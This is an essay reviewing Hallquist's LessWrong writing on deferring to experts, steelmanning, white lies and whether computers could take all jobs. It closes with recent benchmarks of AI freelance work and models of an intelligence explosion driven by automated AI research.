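A bigger problem is that the two numbers cover different groups, so Hallquist's figure is a guess that could be far off in either direction. Berlinerblau was guessing how many atheists were in one crowd of a thousand, while Carrier was listing doubters wherever he knew of them, and not all of them were unbelievers. Brodie has argued that he can reject a historical Jesus and remain a good Catholic, and Kurt Noll calls himself "theistic off the job". Without those two, there are four doubters in twenty-four, and the share who accept a historical Jesus rises to 83%. If the whole field has twice as many unbelievers as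 Berlinerblau's crowd, all six doubters are only one in eight, and the share is 87.5%. But if one scholar silently doubts for each one who has spoken up, Hallquist's original calculation gives 50%.

The rule about predictable opinions also causes trouble for him here. He says himself that nearly all the unbelievers in the field used to be believers. They may not want to give up Jesus's existence after giving up so much else they believed about him, and atheists who want a hearing from Christian colleagues have a reason to avoid a view those colleagues find embarrassing. Many of these unbelieving scholars may never have examined the question. Bart Ehrman, an agnostic who wrote a book arguing that Jesus existed, described it as the first attempt of its kind in his field. So one might have predicted that most of these scholars would accept a historical Jesus whatever the evidence.

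Hallquist partly answers this by pointing out that many liberal Christian and Jewish scholars have accepted that there was no historical Moses. Attachment to a founder therefore doesn't always stop scholars from doubting that he existed, and it is some evidence for a historical Jesus that so few have come to doubt his existence. A commenter objected that the scholars who agree that Jesus existed can't agree on who he was. Hallquist replied that many of them, perhaps most, see him as an apocalyptic preacher who wrongly predicted the end of the world, a view Hallquist also finds plausible. He had also read both sides and thought the defenders of a historical Jesus had the stronger arguments. That is probably a better reason for his conclusion than the number of scholars who agree, but a non-expert can't borrow it.

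### Can a whole field be wrong?

Another commenter accused Hallquist of forcing very different activities into the category of "expertise". The commenter argued that a lack of consensus may show that experts are unreliable, but that a strong consensus can come from shared bias as easily as from good research. Hallquist replied that bias sometimes produces majorities of 70 or 80% but rarely more than 95%, and that in those rare cases the cause is something obvious like religion or nationalism. He asked for a counterexample.

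The commenter suggested continental drift, black holes, the germ theory of disease and the idea that the earth goes round the sun, all of which experts had resisted. Hallquist asked whether this was due to bias, and whether non-experts at the time could have known better. The second question is the right test for a rule addressed to non-experts. Before Tycho Brahe's observations in the sixteenth century, as someone else in the thread pointed out, nobody had data good enough to choose between the leading theories of the planets, so a layman who rejected the consensus would have been right by luck.

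In *The Statistician's Fallacy*, from December 2013, Hallquist discussed a more tempting reason to reject experts. People who know statistics can find mistakes in many other fields, and may conclude that they know better than the specialists. Hallquist thinks that if a solid majority of the specialists agree on a conclusion, their other evidence very likely supports it, even when one statistical argument for it is bad. A commenter objected that academics have an incentive to overstate the power of their own methods, so their mistakes may all be biased in the same direction. If so, the mistakes won't cancel out, and a large body of evidence is less reassuring than Hallquist supposes. Asked for examples, the commenter named nutrition, macroeconomics, cultural anthropology and women's studies. Hallquist disputed the nutrition example and said he didn't know enough about the last two.

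Other readers thought that he deferred too little. One wrote that when experts split on a yes-or-no question, the minority may well be right, but that doesn't mean your own judgement will do better than siding with the majority. Hallquist agreed that it often makes sense to lean weakly towards the most common expert view, and to depart from it on issues you have studied carefully. Another reader answered that the typical expert is also intelligent and has studied the subject for longer, and asked why you would back yourself against the experts if you wouldn't back another well-read amateur.

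Gregory Lewis, a doctor and effective altruist, generalised this idea in *In Defence of Epistemic Modesty* (2017). He argued that on most questions you should give almost no weight to which view you find most persuasive, and adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts. Hallquist's rules are much more permissive, because they let outsiders form their own views where experts disagree. One objection to Lewis is that if everyone deferred, nobody would contribute an independent opinion to the consensus. He answers that you should keep track of what you would think on your own, and report it, but act on what the experts think. Another objection, which is harder to answer, is that choosing the experts already takes judgement, as the dispute over philosophers of religion shows. This applies to Hallquist too, and his rule about predictable opinions is an attempt to address it with as little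 judgement as possible.

### LessWrong's opinion of itself

In early 2014, Hallquist complained in *Self-Congratulatory Rationalism* that many people on LessWrong seemed to think of themselves as paragons of rationality and expected others to agree. He thought their behaviour showed otherwise. The mathematician Robert Aumann had proved that two ideal reasoners who start from the same assumptions can't go on disagreeing once each knows the other's estimate, knows that the other knows theirs, and so on. LessWrong's members often cited this theorem but still disagreed for years. Hallquist inferred that they didn't consider each other ideal reasoners, and he thought they were right not to. He wrote that when you ask people for their evidence, you are telling them that you don't trust their rationality enough to take their word.

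Wei Dai, a regular on the forum, disagreed, because you often can't tell from people's estimates what evidence they have. Suppose Alice and Bob both start at even odds on some claim, and Alice's evidence moves her to 2 to 1 while Bob's moves him to 4 to 1. If their evidence is independent, they should both end up at 8 to 1. If Bob's evidence already includes Alice's, they should end up at 4 to 1. The quickest way to find out is to ask. Hallquist replied that two people who trusted each other could still converge by noticing how far the other moved. That may be so for ideal reasoners, but people find it much easier to talk, so Hallquist was wrong to treat asking as a sign of distrust. His broader point still holds, since plenty of disagreements on LessWrong continued after everyone had explained their evidence.

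He was also tired of hearing that the forum's members were too intelligent to make bad arguments. A survey had put their average IQ at around 145. Hallquist's counterexample was Alvin Plantinga's modal ontological argument, which starts from the premise that a supremely great being, one that must exist in every possible world, is at least possible. In a standard system of logic, it follows that the being exists. But you can start just as well from the premise that such a being possibly doesn't exist, and the same logic then proves that it doesn't. Hallquist thought that only a very clever person could have devised the argument, but that it would look convincing only to someone who badly wanted to believe the conclusion.

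The essay comes closest to his view of experts when he argues that, because philosophers never agree on whether someone has solved a problem, the profession can't reward people for being right and instead rewards them for looking clever. In such a field, he gives no weight to how many people hold a view, however bright they are, and he saw no reason to treat LessWrong differently. Its members' habit of calling partisanship "blue-green politics" struck him as a way to feel superior while repeating a complaint as old as the American republic.

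The longest reply in the comments defended much of what Hallquist attacked. The commenter argued that nearly everyone is overconfident, so people need some check on their own feeling that an opponent is talking nonsense. The commenter considered intelligence a poor check, but better than none. For the same reason, the commenter thought almost nobody interpreted other people's arguments too charitably. Hallquist conceded this last point, but he objected to selective charity, which people extend to their own group on the grounds that its members are obviously rational. One of them once told him, "You need to interpret me more charitably, because you know I'm sane."

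The commenter then asked how Hallquist decided whom to take seriously. Hallquist listed people's record of saying reasonable things, how academics regarded them and their ideas, and warning signs such as a non-expert calling the mainstream view obviously stupid. The commenter replied that a creationist could use the same list to ignore Richard Dawkins, whose record would look terrible to the creationist. Barry Marshall also showed plenty of warning signs when he was trying to convince doctors that bacteria cause ulcers. He complained that the establishment wouldn't listen, and he drank the bacteria as an experiment on himself. He later won a Nobel Prize. Hallquist answered that accounts of Marshall's rejection exaggerate it. He added that education couldn't pick out the good dissenters, because the people in question basically all have doctorates, and that the commenter had admitted there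 was no good way to measure their IQ directly.

Neither of them had a way to recognise the next Marshall. Hallquist's list works well enough for deciding whom to ignore. But because it relies heavily on academic opinion, it helps much less in fields where he thinks that opinion is worth little, including philosophy, his own subject.

### A strong case for a young earth

Around the same time, Hallquist tested how far the forum's enthusiasm for steelmanning went. In *Steelmanning Young Earth Creationism*, he sketches the best case for the belief that God made the world less than ten thousand years ago. Ken Ham's organisation, Answers in Genesis, holds that creationists and scientists have the same facts but interpret them through different assumptions. Hallquist noticed that this resembles respectable philosophy of science. According to the Duhem-Quine thesis, scientists can never test a hypothesis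 without also relying on background assumptions, so a believer can always blame a failed prediction on one of those assumptions. Robert Pennock, a philosopher who testified against intelligent design in court, had argued that you can't refute a young earth without assuming that nature runs without miracles. A creationist could ask why science has to assume that, and could propose a Christian science with different assumptions.

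Hallquist didn't believe any of this. He thought that if a philosophy of science makes creationism look good, that counts against the philosophy. When someone asked what the exercise was for, he said he had learned that LessWrong's members generally agreed you shouldn't steelman stupid positions, but he still wondered when he was allowed to refuse to steelman something on those grounds.

One good reply was that people steelman a view to learn something from it, and creationism offers very little to learn. Another was that any version strong enough to survive the evidence is no longer the view that creationists hold. The order of the fossils and the distribution of living species count against them unless God faked the evidence, and a God who fakes evidence could explain anything. These replies justify not steelmanning creationism, but they don't quite answer Hallquist, because you have to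 decide that a view has nothing to teach you before you have looked for its best form. His own rule about overwhelming majorities would let a non-expert decide that about creationism, which almost no biologist or geologist accepts, but it wouldn't excuse anyone from steelmanning a view merely because LessWrong found it silly.

### White lies

*White Lies* has less to do with expertise. Hallquist wrote it for members of the community whose stance against lying he considered extreme. One man at a meetup had announced that he never lied, even in a game that depends on it. Hallquist added that he wasn't urging basically honest people, who already accept the usual white lies, to become less honest. He opens with a speech to Harry Potter, whom the speaker describes as making "a game of lying with truths", which suits the subject because people who never say anything false can still mislead each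 other.

The best objection in the comments to *White Lies* was about incentives. If you tell a friend that you like her awful haircut, you do nothing to help her get a better one next time. This is a real drawback, and it grows if friends come to expect flattery, because then they learn little even from sincere praise. But the objection depends on the friend being able to use the truth. The commenters also discussed a nurse reassuring a patient in intensive care who badly needs to keep speaking up about problems. A white lie may encourage the patient to do that, and "Don't worry about it" may not work as well.

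Hallquist's complaint about self-congratulation also applies here. He had met people on LessWrong who found it ridiculous that they might ever react badly to the truth, and he thought they were claiming more rationality than they had shown. Anyone who believes they would never react badly to the truth will see little need for white lies.

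## Questions about artificial intelligence

Hallquist's main piece on AI is a draft paper for philosophers, *Could Robots Take All Our Jobs?*, which he posted on LessWrong. The draft dates from 2013, since he refers to a 2012 publication as last year's. He asks whether anything about minds, mathematics or physics prevents computers from doing the work people do. Asking about jobs lets him avoid disputes over what intelligence is and whether the brain is a machine. He also sets aside the possibility that customers would pay extra for a human bartender, because machines that could do everything else would still matter a great deal.

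### The simulated mathematician

The argument begins with an example from Daniel Dennett. A simulated storm gets nobody wet, but if a computer simulated a mathematician and printed a proof, the proof would be as good as any other. Even John Searle, the philosopher best known for denying that running a program could amount to understanding, agreed that such a simulation could do in practice what mathematicians do. Hallquist extends the example to any work people can do on a computer and send to a client, such as jobs on the freelancing website Elance. He thinks much manual work is similar, because controlling a robot's body is often harder than building it.

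Whether such a simulation is possible depends on what Hallquist calls bottom-up predictability. This is the claim that knowing the initial state of a system's smallest parts and the laws they follow lets you predict, in principle, what the whole system will do, or at least how probable each outcome is. Descartes would have denied it, since he thought the soul acts on the body. It would also be false if atoms followed extra laws when they joined into larger wholes, an idea the philosopher C. D. Broad discussed in 1925. Within a couple of years, physicists began to explain chemistry with quantum mechanics, which made such laws much less plausible. Hallquist, who had nearly taken a degree in neuroscience, admits that he has no general argument for the claim and relies on what he knows of the sciences.

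If the claim is true and computers can simulate the basic laws of physics, they can in principle simulate a person at work. Doing this particle by particle would take an absurd amount of computing power, so Hallquist treats it only as a thought experiment.

One commenter found the paper too long for such a simple point, saying that anyone who accepts that the brain is physical must accept that somebody could build a machine to do what it does. Hallquist replied that he was making the stronger claim that the kinds of machine we already know how to build could do it. A brain could be entirely physical and still use some process that no digital computer can imitate. The physicist Roger Penrose and several philosophers present themselves as accepting a physical mind while doubting that computers could match it, and the commenter's short argument doesn't address their doubts.

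### What no computer can do

In 1936, Alan Turing described an idealised computer, now called a Turing machine, with unlimited memory and as much time as it needs. A task is Turing computable if some Turing machine can do it. Some tasks are not Turing computable, no matter how fast the hardware is.

One argument against AI starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that any consistent formal system capable of basic arithmetic has a true statement it can't prove. Turing machines have the same limitation. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that people can see that the unprovable statement is true, so the mind can't be a Turing machine, and Roger Penrose later defended a similar argument. Hallquist points out that Lucas has to assume that human reasoning is consistent and that we could recognise the unprovable statement for every possible system.

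He also borrows Searle's reply that a simulated mathematician needn't contain any theory of mathematics, because the program could just calculate what the neurons do. This isn't enough on its own, because a program that simulates neurons is still a Turing machine, and Gödel's theorem therefore limits what it can correctly prove. The weaker part of Lucas's argument is the assumption that people would do better. For a program as complicated as a brain, the statement it couldn't prove would probably be far too long for anyone to recognise as true. A commenter added that a computer could also give reasons for thinking that arithmetic is probably consistent, without attempting a formal proof.

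The philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot raised another possibility, hypercomputation, which is computing things that no Turing machine can. The standard example is solving the halting problem, which means working out, for any program, whether it will eventually stop or run forever. Copeland and Proudfoot claim only that nobody knows whether physics allows hypercomputation, not that brains do it. Hallquist answers that the proposals tend to rely on implausible physics. Some need components with unlimited precision, whereas he cites an estimate that a neuron conveys about three to seven bits each time it fires. A commenter pointed out that people can't solve the halting problem either. People can tell that some programs will stop, but computer programs can do that too.

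Other proposals need infinite time. Readers of another LessWrong post, *Can somebody explain this to me?*, discussed solutions to Einstein's equations in which a computer could run forever while an observer waited only a finite time for the answer. One reader objected that a real computer gives off heat, so infinite radiation would build up in that finite time and wreck the arrangement. Another said that infinite time is useless without infinite memory. A computer with n bits of memory has only 2^n possible states, so within 2^n steps it must stop or start repeating itself. If the brain's size and precision are also limited, as Hallquist thinks, an ordinary computer should in principle be able to reproduce what the brain does.

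### What a computer can do only too slowly

A computer that can do something in principle might still take longer than the age of the universe to do it. Hallquist once joked on Twitter that sophisticated critics should claim that AI is NP-complete. NP-complete problems have solutions that are easy to check, but no known method can solve them quickly in every case. In *Who thinks quantum computing will be necessary for AI?*, he asked about a more serious version of this idea. He had heard interested amateurs suggest that human-level AI might need a quantum computer, and he wanted to find out whether any academics thought so for a second version of his article.

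Quantum computers can't compute anything that a Turing machine can't. An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computer, but the time this takes can grow exponentially. The most direct method has to track 2^n numbers for n quantum bits, and for 300 bits that is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. One commenter said an exponential slowdown basically means the job can't be done. Another replied that many people who connect quantum computing with the mind say it is fundamentally necessary, and that the possibility of simulation refutes at least that claim. Both were right, but Hallquist was asking about speed, so showing that simulation is possible doesn't settle his question.

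The writer Gwern Branwen asked which quantum effects the brain exploits, and which methods important to AI would benefit enough from a quantum computer to make the difference. Hallquist knew of none, and thought AI was "neither impossible nor would require anything like QC". If he had to argue the other side, he would start with the fact that the computation needed to simulate chemistry exactly grows exponentially with the number of atoms. But he expected approximations to be good enough to simulate a brain.

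The best answer in the thread was that quantum states in the brain decay far too fast to compute with. A quantum computer works only while its parts stay in a delicate joint state, which contact with warm surroundings destroys, and neurons signal with currents of ions in warm liquid. The physicist Max Tegmark, whom Hallquist cites in his article, had estimated that such states last less than a trillionth of a second in the brain, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. Someone objected that birds seem to use quantum effects to navigate. Others replied that using a quantum effect is different from quantum computing, and that the transistors in ordinary laptops use quantum effects too.

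David Pearce, a philosopher in the thread, was unconvinced. He thinks that separate neurons can't explain how sights and sounds join into a single experience, but that brief quantum states might. He predicted that fine enough measurements would find states matching our experience where Tegmark's supporters expect noise. His theory is testable, but it is mainly about consciousness, whereas Hallquist had deliberately limited his argument to the work a computer could produce. Pearce also predicted that ordinary computers would never efficiently do complex real-world tasks that depend on this kind of unity, which is closer to Hallquist's question.

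Another commenter thought the talk of quantum computers obscured a more ordinary problem, the lack of computing power. The commenter said that simulating all 100 trillion connections in a brain on the hardware of the day might cost hundreds of billions of dollars or more, and estimated that even supercomputers had only about one ten-thousandth of the power AI needed. By that reasoning, human-level AI was a long way off even if ordinary computers could in principle achieve it.

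### Hardware, software and luck

Hallquist had left similar questions open in his article. Computers had improved because engineers kept shrinking transistors, which can't continue once transistors are a few atoms across. He said he wasn't the right person to judge the alternatives. Even with good enough hardware, people might never find the right program among all the possible ones.

Hallquist pointed out that the existence of human brains is weak evidence that the search is easy. Natural selection produced them without any foresight, which seems to limit how hard the search can be. But human-like brains might appear on only one in a million of the planets that already have something like mammals, and anyone asking the question would still be on a planet where they did.

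He also suggested that much of the difficulty could be avoided, because a program that replaces a worker only has to copy the worker's outward behaviour, not a brain. Machine learning trained on records of what people do might be enough. Language models developed much like this. Companies trained them to predict text that people had written, and the models learned to do many of the tasks in it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* how progress in mathematics and coding has since come to rely on a different method, in which models make their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed.

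All of this runs on ordinary digital chips, so no task that current models can do requires quantum computing. The Remote Labor Index, from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, now provides a good test of Hallquist's Elance example. It consists of 240 paid projects by freelancers on Upwork, which Elance became after a merger. The projects include architectural designs, videos and data analysis, and half of them took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human judges compare each AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

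The best AI agent completed 2.5% of the projects in October 2025. By July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had completed 16.1%, according to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report. The gain may not all come from a better model, because the test's developers had added a second agent that criticised the work like a demanding client and sent it back. They also allowed Fable 5 $150 a project, compared with $50 for the other models.

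In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested models on the regular work of their research organisation, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The two best models averaged 65% on the scoring rubric. These results support Hallquist's claim that ordinary computers can do a wide range of human work. They also make his worry about finding the software much less pressing. Developers have found software for a good deal of this work without repeating evolution, so it matters less whether humans were a fluke.

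But the models still fail most of the freelance projects. Their large improvement in less than a year, on the same basic kind of hardware, gives little reason to think that the remaining projects need an ability no computer has, as someone who agrees with Penrose could argue. Doing a project is also not the same as taking someone's job. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier* (2026), a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelancers was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours.

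### The intelligence explosion

At the end of the article, Hallquist says that if computers could take most jobs, the consequences might be much bigger than unemployment, but he puts off discussing them. He is not known to have disputed the intelligence explosion in any post or comment. His questions about hardware and software are still relevant to it, because the argument for it assumes that AI can keep finding better software for the available hardware.

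The mathematician I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that a machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, and so on. Yudkowsky's 2013 report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, is about how much further improvement each improvement would make possible. Some of his evidence came from evolution. In *New report*, the post announcing the report, he took the growth of our ancestors' brains as a sign that extra brain tissue had become more useful, presumably because the wiring had improved. The economist Robin Hanson had objected in earlier debates that progress mostly comes from many small innovations by many people and firms, so a single AI project was unlikely to outgrow everyone else.

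Researchers now express Yudkowsky's question as a number, r, for the returns to research effort. In a common version of the model, r is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, so the workforce grows in proportion to software efficiency. If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the last, and if r is 0.5, each takes twice as long as the one before. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, the next takes about nine and a half months and the one after that about seven and a half. In that case, infinitely many doublings would occur in less than five years.

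Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. If r stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, AI progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. The estimates rely on limited data, and a value below 1 would mean progress slowed down.

The time it takes to get from one AI to its improved successor could also easily limit how fast AI improves. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a paper from the research group Forethought, Toby Ord (2026) shows that growth can't become infinite at a finite date unless this time rapidly approaches zero. Large training runs can take three months or more, although developers can also improve a model without retraining it from the start. Ord adds that growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite, so progress could still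 accelerate dramatically even if there is a limit to how short this time can get.

Hallquist wondered whether chips could keep improving. A more immediate question is whether AI can keep improving without many more chips, since researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Better software alone probably can't sustain an intelligence explosion if those tests have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but it might if small tests are a good guide to large systems. Chan and colleagues think the evidence is still inconclusive. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues add in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that human labour could become the scarce input if AI agents lack the "taste" to do some parts of research.

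Meanwhile, AI is quickly taking over the research. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 26% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March. Chan and colleagues think the resulting productivity gains are still too small to start an explosion, but that newer systems are probably getting close. They also calculate that once AI matches expert researchers at about today's running costs, one leading developer could run the equivalent of millions of them. A workforce of that size could produce many small innovations inside one company, which weakens Hanson's objection but doesn't remove it, since rival companies might have workforces just as large.
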